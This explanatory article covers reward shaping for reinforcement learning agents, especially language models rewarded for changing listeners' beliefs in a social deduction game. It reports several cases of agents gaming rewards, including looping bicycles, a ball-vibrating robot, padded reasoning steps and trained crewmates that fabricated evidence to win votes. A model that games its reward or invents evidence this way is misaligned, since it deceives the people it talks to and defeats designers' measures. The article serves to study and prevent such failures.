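# Designing intermediate rewards from language signals in reinforcement learning

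## Sparse rewards, intermediate rewards and signals from language

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A program that learns draughts this way might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward during the game, without being told which moves were good.

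When an agent's actions are messages to people or to other agents, the reward can take a long time to arrive. A negotiating agent gets its reward when the deal closes or collapses, and its individual messages get no separate reward. Designers therefore add rewards for events they can detect during the conversation, such as a listener changing her mind, a voter switching sides or a lie being exposed. The reward for the result is the *outcome reward*. It is *sparse* if it arrives so rarely or so late that most actions get no usable feedback. An *intermediate reward* is any extra reward that arrives before the outcome, and adding one is *reward shaping*.

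A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each situation, it gives the probability of every possible action. An *episode* is one complete run, such as one game. The *return* from step t is the reward from there to the end,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a win twenty steps away counts for about 0.36. At γ = 1 it counts in full, which is the common choice for language models because their episodes are finite. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

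### Five players and one vote

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of Among Us. In this game crewmates do chores around a map while a hidden impostor kills them off. When somebody finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. Take away the map, the chores and the killing, and a much smaller game remains:

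- Red, Blue, Green and Yellow are crewmates. Purple is the impostor, has secretly sabotaged the engine room, and is the only one who knows everybody's role.
- Each player speaks twice, which makes ten messages. Then each player votes for one other player, and whoever has the most votes is out.
- If Purple is out, the crewmates win and get +1 each. If anyone else is out, or the vote is a tie, they lose and get −1. (In the full game a wrong vote need not be fatal, since play goes on.)
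- A crewmate with no evidence has four suspects and no reason to prefer any of them, so each crewmate starts with a belief of 0.25 in the true impostor.

*Belief* here means the probability a player assigns to a claim, in this case "Purple is the impostor". The *speaker* is the player who may be rewarded for a message, and the *listeners* are the players whose responses provide the signal.

Now suppose Red saw Purple leave the engine room and reports it. Blue's belief that Purple is the impostor rises from 0.25 to 0.70, and Green's and Yellow's rise to 0.40, so the average over the three listeners doubles to 0.50. Purple replies that Red was the one in the engine room. Green and Yellow are convinced and join Purple in voting Red out, three votes to two, and every crewmate gets −1. Training on the outcome alone then makes Red's report less likely next time, even though it was the most useful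 message of the game.

In another game, Red says only that everyone should think carefully before voting, which changes no one's beliefs. Blue then describes in detail seeing the sabotage, and all four crewmates vote for Purple. Red's remark is credited with the +1 reward along with Blue's account.

### One result for ten messages

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed and sparse rewards as separate difficulties, because a delayed reward comes long after the action that determined it, while sparse rewards give no feedback on most actions. The five-player game has both problems, and its result also depends on what the other four players say and do. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this applies to votes as well as messages, since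 a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win because enough others voted correctly.

Averaging over many games does eventually separate Red's report from Red's platitude, but slowly. Suppose a certain kind of message raises the crewmates' chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which is a large effect for one remark in ten. The average return then rises from 0 to 0.1, but the standard deviation across games is about 1. Detecting the difference at two standard errors takes roughly 800 games with the message and 800 without it. Training has to make this comparison for every kind of message at once, while the players keep changing.

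In the Among Us experiments, crewmates trained on wins and losses, with small extra rewards for finished chores, won far more often than the untrained model but did not learn to find the impostor. Even when training began from a model that could already do so, the skill soon disappeared, and the crewmates ended up voting for every player with equal probability.

Ten messages is also a short episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives 10 to more than 100 turns as typical for agents that use tools or browse the web; in one software-engineering set-up, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If such a run fails because of one bad step at turn 3, dozens of sound later steps get the same penalty. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a failed run may contain many actions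 that brought the agent closer to its goal.

The evidence doesn't show that more frequent rewards are always better. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied tool-using agents whose only reward came from a check on the final state, and compared two ways of dividing that reward among the steps. Spreading it evenly worked better than concentrating it on the steps that a rule of thumb picked out as important. A control with shuffled credit suggested that the cause was the concentration itself rather than a poor choice of steps. *VETTA* (2026), which estimates credit for whole responses and single tokens together, reached 84.9% success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense ones, using the same small model.

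Neither result comes from a task where the agent has to persuade somebody, so they don't settle the matter for conversation. Unlike dividing up a final score, rewarding a change in the listener's belief adds information that the final score lacks, and the case for doing so depends on how good that information is.

### How the reward changes a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. This makes it a policy already, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so training only has to adjust the probabilities. In the formal version in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the whole reward comes at the token that ends the response, and the reward for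 every earlier token is zero.

Conversation adds a second level to credit assignment, which must identify both the message that mattered and the words that mattered within it. The natural unit of action is a whole message, and the response depends on people or agents whose thoughts the speaker can't see. Most rewards that designers derive from listeners help identify which message mattered, but leave the training algorithm to assign credit among its words.

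**PPO**, or proximal policy optimization, is the older of the two main algorithms. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that point. A second network, the value function, usually learns to predict the expected outcome. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but it caps the gain from any single update. With the common setting of 0.2, moving an action's probability more than 20% in the favourable direction brings no further gain. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The capped version averaged 0.82, and the same method with no cap or penalty averaged −0.39.

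**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimization, does not use a value function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the model produces several responses to one prompt, and each response's score relative to the group's mean and standard deviation becomes the advantage of every token in it. Suppose eight games from the same starting position end in two wins (+1) and six losses (−1). The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so every token the crewmate produced, including platitudes, gets +1.73 in a winning game and −0.58 in a losing one. If all eight games are lost, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. An intermediate reward can help here, since the lost games may still differ in how much the crewmate persuaded the listeners.

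**DPO**, or direct preference optimization, avoids the reinforcement learning loop. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. A designer could build such pairs from a conversational signal by taking two messages from the same point in a discussion and preferring the one that moved the listeners further, so the signal would only have to rank the messages correctly.

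The **KL penalty** is a cost for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. In practice each token costs β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability. If a token's probability has gone from 0.02 to 0.20, then at β = 0.04 it costs about 0.09. That is small next to a win, but it adds up over a long message.

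According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. In the Among Us experiments, the penalty was needed just to keep the crewmates' discussions intelligible. When its weight was too low, the discussions turned into random tokens after a few rounds of training.

Opinion on the penalty has shifted, though. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs on reasoning tasks that succeeded without it, and describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits the harm a flawed reward can do without fixing the flaw. But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under a sparse final reward when the penalty was removed, although the penalty in that experiment tied the policy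 to a recent version of itself rather than to a fixed reference model. For rewards read from language, the penalty seems worth having, because text that is no longer English can still change another model's output probabilities.

### Belief, behaviour and truth

With an intermediate reward in place, the agent trains on

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{intermediate}}$$

where the *weight* λ sets how much the extra reward counts. If the designer pays for the change in the listeners' average belief and sets λ to 1, Red's report about the engine room earns +0.25 on the spot, before Purple has had a chance to reply. The −1 still arrives at the end. One way of paying for such changes, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy as it was under certain conditions; other ways can lead to proxy exploitation, where the measured reward rises and the real goal gains nothing or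 suffers. A lot therefore depends on what the signal measures.

One option is to measure what listeners believe. Sarkar and colleagues asked every crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom they would vote for at that moment, and recorded the probability they gave to the true impostor. This gives a number for every message, including messages that shift a listener's belief only slightly. It doesn't measure whether anyone acts on the belief or whether the message was true. The method also requires knowing the correct answer, which is easy in a game with a known impostor but often impossible in an argument about policy. The quality of the reward also depends on the listener's judgment, because a gullible listener will reward almost any message.

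Designers can instead look at what listeners do, such as how they vote, what they reply and whether they donate. Behaviour is closer to the outcome, and designers can observe it without asking listeners what they think. But it misses changes in belief that are too small to change an action. Suppose Green's belief is 0.40 on Red and 0.25 on Purple, and a message from Red raises Purple to 0.38. Green still votes for Red, so a reward based on votes gives Red nothing for a message that nearly worked. Designers also can't tell from a vote alone why it was cast. Blue may vote for Purple because of Red's report or because of something Blue saw earlier. Nor can they tell whether the message behind the vote was honest.

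That last gap matters in practice because the trained crewmates in the Among Us experiments sometimes made up evidence to get enough votes to eject the right player. If Purple is the impostor, a made-up sighting of Purple raises other players' belief that Purple is guilty, wins votes and helps the team to its +1 reward, so measures of belief, behaviour and outcome all favour the lie. Penalising it requires a measure of whether the message is true. This can come from the game's record of where each player was, or from a *lie detector*, a classifier that labels messages as truthful or deceptive from their text or from the model's internal activations.

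A reward for truth alone doesn't measure whether a message helped. "I was in the cafeteria" may be accurate but useless, and a true statement can also do harm. If Green walked through the engine room long before the sabotage, Red could truthfully say so, turn the vote against an innocent crewmate and lose the game, yet still be rewarded for the message.

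## How reward shaping is studied in sparse-reward tasks

An agent with an intermediate reward usually collects more reward because the designer gives out more. To find out whether the extra reward helps, researchers train two agents for the same number of steps in the same environment, one with the outcome reward alone and the other with both rewards. They then score both agents on the outcome. In the five-player game, they would compare how often the crewmates eject Purple, without counting any reward Red received for changing Blue's beliefs.

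The agent that learns faster may not perform better after training. A shaped agent might reach a 60% win rate in half as many games as an outcome-only agent, then stay at 60% while the outcome-only agent keeps improving. A good experiment therefore measures both how quickly successes accumulate during training and how well the finished policy performs.

### Grid worlds and hard games

The simplest test environment is a grid world, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) tested shaping on such boards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) describes a board with the start and goal in opposite corners, where each step gives a reward of −1 and one move in five goes in a random direction. Trying to move towards the goal therefore brings the agent about 0.8 of a square closer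 on average, so a position 8 squares away is about 10 steps from the end. Ng and colleagues used −10 as the potential of that position. Moving to a square 7 away raises the potential to −8.75, which gives the agent a shaping reward of 1.25. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal.

A grid world is small enough for researchers to compute the best policy exactly, so they can check whether a new reward changes it. They can't do this for a long video game or a conversation, so they can only train agents and compare them.

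The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became a standard example of a hard sparse-reward task. The player climbs through rooms of ladders, ropes and skulls, and earns nothing until reaching a key. Falling off a platform or touching the skull on the way is fatal. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes training an agent with A3C, a common algorithm at the time, using only the game's own rewards. After 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, the agent still scored 0, and its actions usually killed it almost immediately. It got farther when the researchers rewarded it for reaching locations they had picked by hand in the first room.

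Outperforming an outcome-only agent that never succeeds is weak evidence that an intermediate reward is useful. The comparison is more informative when the outcome-only agent sometimes succeeds, because the intermediate reward could then also lower the success rate.

### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their own account, which Klassen quotes. Part of every circle led towards the goal and earned a reward, and the rest cost nothing. (The story has shifted in retelling: *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) has the bicycle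 circling near the goal.)

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. To encourage the bicycle to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right then gives +2 and a move left gives −1, so going right and back again gives +1 instead of the original −2. With no discount and no time limit, the bicycle can collect more reward by repeating this loop than by finishing.

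Discounting can hide this flaw in the reward. Starting from the far left with γ = 0.99, the best endless loop is worth about 54 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the flawed reward still gives the right policy. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 504 and the goal about 106, so the reward favors looping. A designer who tested only γ = 0.99 would miss the flaw. With γ = 1, the total reward from such a loop is finite only if the episode has a length limit.

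Subtracting 3 from the reward for every move left fixes the problem. The loop then has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. Potential-based shaping generalises this fix, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lacked the potential-based form.

A designer who wants a simulated soccer player to score might similarly reward it for touching the ball, since it can't score without reaching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, which credits the story to Ng and colleagues, describes a robot that stood next to the ball and vibrated rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the agent alternates between touching and not touching the ball because each new contact earns the reward again.

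The same thing could happen in a conversation. Suppose a designer rewards Red for every rise in the listeners' average belief that Purple is guilty, but doesn't penalize Red when the belief falls. Red accuses Purple, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and Red receives a reward of 0.25. Red then withdraws the accusation, which returns the average to 0.25 without penalty, and repeats it for another 0.25. The listeners end up believing what they would have believed after one accusation, but Red has received twice the reward.

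Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, limited such rewards differently. They bred teams for the 1998 RoboCup simulation league by genetic programming, which keeps the better programs in a population and recombines them. They judged goals alone too sparse a measure, since a random team almost never scores. So they gave partial credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half, but capped these credits at about a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of a point, respectively. Each goal earned one point, up to ten, and a win earned 20 points more than a draw. A team could gain a little by staying near the ball, but never enough to make up for a goal. Once teams could score, the partial credits had almost no effect on which of them survived.

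Evolutionary methods score each game as a whole, so a cap on intermediate reward is easy to apply. An agent that is rewarded at every step can collect a tiny reward hundreds of times, so the designer has to limit both the size of each reward and the total over an episode.

### How shaping saves samples

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) mathematically analyzes how much training a good intermediate reward can save. With no hint about where the reward is, even a good exploration method may have to visit every state at least once. For example, if an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and the goal is at the left end, it wastes the time it spends exploring the right half.

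Gupta and colleagues began with UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried. In its simplest form the bonus shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. They then assumed that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of V*(s), the best return the agent could get from state s, and that it satisfies

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

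Here β, which is at least 1, sets how far the estimate Ṽ may fall below the true value. (It is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which uses the same letter.) The modified algorithm reduces the exploration bonus in states with a low Ṽ and caps its own estimate of a state's value at βṼ.

Suppose a door leads into a side corridor where Ṽ is 0.2, and β is 1.5, so nothing in the corridor can be worth more than βṼ = 0.3. If another route from the same spot is worth 0.5, the agent soon stops using the door and never has to explore the rooms beyond it. The bound on the number of visits before this happens scales with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.2.

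The benefit appears in the *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start. The main term in the bound that Gupta and colleagues prove grows with the square root of the number of states that can't be ruled out using the estimate, whereas for UCBVI it grows with the square root of the total number of states. If the estimate eliminates three quarters of the states, this term falls by half.

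The experiments used three small mazes: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor with the goal on one side and many useless states on the other. The version that used the estimate both to cap the value estimates and to scale the bonus accumulated the least regret. Capping usually helped more than scaling. The gain was much larger in the double corridor, where the agent could ignore one whole side, than in the single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Moderate errors in the estimate made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

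These results support shaping, with two reservations. Gupta and colleagues produced their estimates by randomly distorting the true optimal values, and a designer who knew those values wouldn't need reinforcement learning. Their method also uses the estimates to steer exploration instead of adding them to the reward, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary PPO or GRPO run with an extra reward term.

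The condition on Ṽ is still useful for judging a conversational signal. It allows the signal to overrate poor positions, though this slows learning, but limits how far it may underrate good ones. Suppose the crewmates can win by letting Purple talk until Purple contradicts the record of who was where. The listeners' beliefs hardly change before the contradiction, so a signal based on them rates this strategy no higher than idle chat. If a signal gives zero to a position from which the crewmates can still win, no value of β satisfies the condition, and an algorithm that relied on the signal could discard the winning strategy.

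### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Designers usually write reward functions without theoretical guarantees. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In robotics, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes relied on simple, direct shaping that can change which policy is optimal.

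Booth and colleagues studied how trial and error affects reward design in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Performance is measured by the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

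Researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by an outcome measure, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The two rankings hardly agreed, which suggests that how well a reward function works depends on the training setup. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.07 when the discount factor γ changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. With a smaller set of 107 reward functions and four algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function gave a cumulative score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. This gap narrowed when the researchers repeated the test with more runs, but it remained statistically significant.

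For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the outcome measure without shaping. That's a good reason to run the outcome-only agent first. The history of the bicycle task also supports this, since about twenty years later newer algorithms learned to steer the bicycle to its target without shaping.

In a second experiment, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the game and choose an algorithm. Every available algorithm could learn from the outcome alone, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. Fifty-three percent of all participants submitted a reward whose best policy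 was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

The most common cause was that people ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a matching number. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. Under this reward, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, about 60 over an episode, without ever eating. When food and water were far apart, this policy earned the most reward, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. Only about 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time.

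Hungry Thirsty is one small game, and many of the comparisons between algorithms were not statistically significant. The result still matters to anyone who rewards changes in belief. A reward's success with GRPO at one weight and one group size is weak evidence that it will work with PPO.

### Rewards from written instructions

Researchers first used language in this area to make reward shaping easier to specify. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) wanted non-experts to be able to guide an agent through Montezuma's Revenge by writing instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The difficulty was converting each instruction into a numerical reward at every step.

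"Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning" trains a network called LEARN to estimate the probability that a sentence matches a list of how often the agent has used each action. The training data came from recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, cut into 2,708 three-second clips. Paid online workers described the clips as instructions, which gave 6,870 descriptions after filtering. The potential is the probability of a match minus the probability of no match. If the agent starts jumping left more often and the probability of a match rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2, or about 0.2, which is then multiplied by the weight λ.

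Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks in the game, each with a reward of +1 for reaching a set position and nothing otherwise. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps per run, with and without the language reward, and counted successful episodes. For each task, they chose the weight λ using only the other 14, so they couldn't tune it to the task being scored.

The outcome-only agents completed 903 episodes on average, and the agents with the language reward completed 1,529, a gain of 69%, which the paper rounds down to 60%. They reached an average of 903 after about 358,000 steps. Because the tasks differed enormously in difficulty, the results by task are more informative than the average. With the language reward, learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, significantly slower on one, and not clearly different on three. The final policy was significantly better on eight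 tasks, with no clear difference on the other seven.

The language reward often helped, and it improved learning speed more reliably than the final result. The signal was crude, because LEARN has no information about what is on the screen or the order of the actions. An agent that jumps left in an empty room gets the same reward as one that jumps over the skull. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extends the method and reports more completed tasks on average than with the original, on 15 tasks from the same game.

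A large language model can help turn language into intermediate rewards without a network trained for a particular game. A designer can ask it whether a description of the agent's latest actions fits an instruction, or which of two descriptions shows more progress. It can also write the reward function as code. This saves a lot of labour, but comparison with training on outcome-only rewards is just as necessary. A system that writes a reward, trains an agent on it, checks the score and revises the reward is doing fast trial-and-error design, and it may keep rewards that happen to suit its training algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated methods should search over rewards and algorithm settings together, instead of fixing the reward first.

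The same questions come up when a language model solves a problem in written steps. The outcome reward depends on the final answer, and the step-level reward depends on how many steps a judge, often another model, considers sound. Suppose each sound step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but twenty sound steps that lead to a wrong answer earn 2.0, so the model gets more reward by padding its solution. The participant in Hungry Thirsty made the same mistake of choosing rewards that are reasonable individually but favour the wrong behaviour when added up.

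A shaped reward can equal the change a step makes in the estimated chance of a correct answer. A step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.3, and a restatement of the previous step earns nothing. The estimate can still be wrong, and a model may learn to write steps that raise it without making a correct answer more likely. Designers should therefore compare the model's final-answer accuracy with that of a model rewarded only for final answers. The model trained on shaped rewards can do worse, as models trained on finer-grained rewards did on tool use and Sokoban.

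### Novelty bonuses, curricula and demonstrations

Shaping is one of several ways to help an agent that rarely receives a reward. Another is a *novelty bonus*, which rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The designer doesn't need to know what progress looks like, so novelty is the better choice in a maze with an unknown exit. However, the agent tries to explore everything, which Gupta and colleagues suggest is why practitioners so often prefer shaping, even though most of the theory concerns exploration bonuses.

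Novelty bonuses are harder to use in conversation. Almost every message of any length is new, so counting exact repetitions gives nearly every message the full bonus, including nonsense. A designer would have to count something coarser, such as which player a message accuses and on what grounds. That requires deciding which differences between messages matter, so the designer may as well reward useful messages directly.

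A *curriculum* keeps the reward unchanged but starts training on easier versions of the task. Andre and Teller used one alongside their partial credits. Each soccer team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. Next it faced players who stood still and kicked any ball that came near, and then the team that had won the 1997 championship. Only teams that scored against the champions went on to play one another. This works well when the task has natural easy versions in which the outcome reward is no longer sparse. In the five-player game, a designer could begin with two suspects instead of four, or with an impostor who never replies to an accusation. A curriculum is safer than shaping in one respect, because the agent is rewarded only for the outcome. But habits from the easy version can be useless later. For example, an agent trained against an impostor who never replies may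 not have learned how to answer a denial.

*Demonstrations* give the agent examples of good behaviour to start from. They suit tasks that people can do but can't easily score step by step, as is often the case with conversation. Even a small amount can help a lot. Andre and Teller found that evolution was very slow to discover how to run to the ball and kick it, so they spent about two hours writing rough routines for this and let evolution improve them. A language model has an even better start because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human conversation.

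However, an agent that starts out producing good messages can get worse when trained only on the outcome, as the Among Us crewmates did. An intermediate reward is worth its risks mainly in that situation, where the agent can already produce good messages but the outcome is too coarse to show which ones were good.

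## When an intermediate reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping extends the fix for the bicycle's reward to any task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential whenever it acts. An action that takes the agent from state s to state s′ earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ must be the discount that the agent applies to all its other rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that this reward leaves the best policy as it was. As Klassen puts the theorem, every policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it, and vice versa. The theorem holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one. It also holds at any weight λ, because λF is simply the reward for a potential λ times as large.

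Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any intermediate reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that provides the guarantee, even if the guarantee only has to hold for a much smaller set of rules about how actions lead to new states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.)

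Rewards that aren't potential-based aren't necessarily harmful. Andre and Teller's credits for kicking the ball weren't potential-based, but caps kept them from outweighing a goal. The theorem doesn't cover such rewards, so a designer who uses one has to show that it is safe in the particular game.

### Why the terms cancel

In a three-action episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with γ = 1, the agent receives an intermediate reward of Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) for the first action, Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) for the second and Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) for the third. Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the three rewards add up to Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Looping through states between the first and the last therefore adds nothing to the total.

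With a discount, the second payment counts γ times as much as the first. The γΦ(s₁) in the first payment therefore cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, which is why the formula has a γ in front of the new potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for an episode of N actions. If U is the return without shaping and U_Φ the return with it, then

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

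The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions help decide how the episode ends and so can change Φ(s_N). Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaped return is then the original return minus the constant Φ(s₀).

Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best. At γ = 1, it also doesn't change which policy best balances reward against the KL penalty, because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's return and the penalty doesn't depend on the potential.

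The cancellation also works from the middle of an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Suppose that at some point in the discussion an accusation is worth 0.3 to Red, a vague remark is worth 0.1, and the potential is 1.0. With shaping they are worth −0.7 and −0.9, so the accusation is still better by 0.2.

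The derivation doesn't restrict how the designer computes Φ, so Φ can depend on the whole transcript so far or on beliefs that the speaker can't see.

### The payment at the end

This example uses the five-player game with γ = λ = 1. The potential is the sum of the four crewmates' beliefs that Purple is the impostor, much like the belief total behind the reward in the Among Us experiments. Each belief starts at 0.25, so the potential starts at 1.0.

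Suppose the discussion raises the sum to 1.6, so the intermediate rewards during the discussion add up to +0.6. Then the players vote, the episode ends and the potential drops to zero. This adds a final intermediate reward of 0 − 1.6 = −1.6, which brings the total to −1.0. If the discussion had raised the sum to 3.0, the rewards would have been +2.0 and −3.0, and if it had lowered the sum to 0.4, they would have been −0.6 and −0.4. The intermediate rewards total −1.0 whatever the players say, so only the outcome reward can make one game's total differ from another's.

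The closing payment looks like a fine for persuading people, so a designer may be tempted to leave it out. Ending the game with convinced listeners then earns a bonus of its own, on top of whatever it does for the vote. This can make a lost game worth more than a won one. In one discussion, all four crewmates end up at 0.45 on Purple, with their remaining suspicion spread over the others, and all four vote for Purple. In another, Red and Blue become certain, but Green and Yellow fall to 0.10, join Purple in voting against Red, and the crewmates lose by three votes to two. With the weight λ at 10, the totals are:

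| Discussion | Final sum of beliefs | Outcome reward | Total without closing payment | Total with closing payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four mildly suspicious | 1.8 | +1 | +9 | −9 |
| Two certain, two unconvinced | 2.2 | −1 | +11 | −11 |

If the closing shaping reward is left out, the lost game has a higher total reward than the won game at any weight above 5. When it is included, the won game's total is 2 higher at every weight, the same margin as without shaping.

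Grześ gives a starker example with two possible end states. The first gives a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no real reward and has a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In earlier work, Grześ had proposed making the last shaping reward zero. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the potential of the state just before the end is left uncancelled and can distort the choice in the same way. Instead, the end state's potential has to be zero, and the agent has to receive the resulting shaping reward.

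The one exception is when every possible end state has the same potential C, so the agent can't gain by choosing among them. Grześ shows that this is harmless when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the leftover term is γᴺC, which is larger in shorter episodes if C is positive. This would reward Red for ending the discussion early, unless all discussions have the same length.

The rule also applies when designers cut a conversation short. Researchers usually cap the number of steps to save computation, and Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, warn that this finite horizon biases potential-based shaping. Grześ addresses this by treating the state at the cut-off as an end state with potential zero, even if that state keeps its ordinary potential when a longer conversation passes through it.

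Small coding errors can bring the bonus back. Suppose the agent trains with γ = 0.95 but the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the intermediate reward. Each message then adds an extra 0.05 × Φ(s′). At a potential of 1.6 that is 0.08 per message, so in a conversation with no fixed length Red gains by keeping convinced listeners talking. Some training code also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which could bring the bonus back by shrinking the closing reward from −1.6 to −1 while leaving the +0.6 unchanged.

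### Paying one speaker among several

The cancellation requires each intermediate reward to start from the potential at which the previous one ended. In a group discussion, it's easy to violate this condition by accident because other players speak between one speaker's turns.

Red's first message raises the summed belief from 1.0 to 1.6. Purple denies everything, and the sum falls back to 1.0. Red speaks again and restores it to 1.6. To reward Red only for Red's own work, a designer might count only the change after each of Red's messages. Red then receives 0.6 twice, or 1.2 in all, although the sum has risen by only 0.6 overall. With the closing reward of −1.6, the total is −0.4, but the theorem requires −1.0.

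The extra 0.6 comes from Purple's denial. The longer the argument continues, the more Red can earn, so Red has a reason to hold back the detail that would settle the matter and to make claims that Purple can easily dispute. Penalising Red for messages that lower the sum wouldn't help, because none of Red's messages lowered it.

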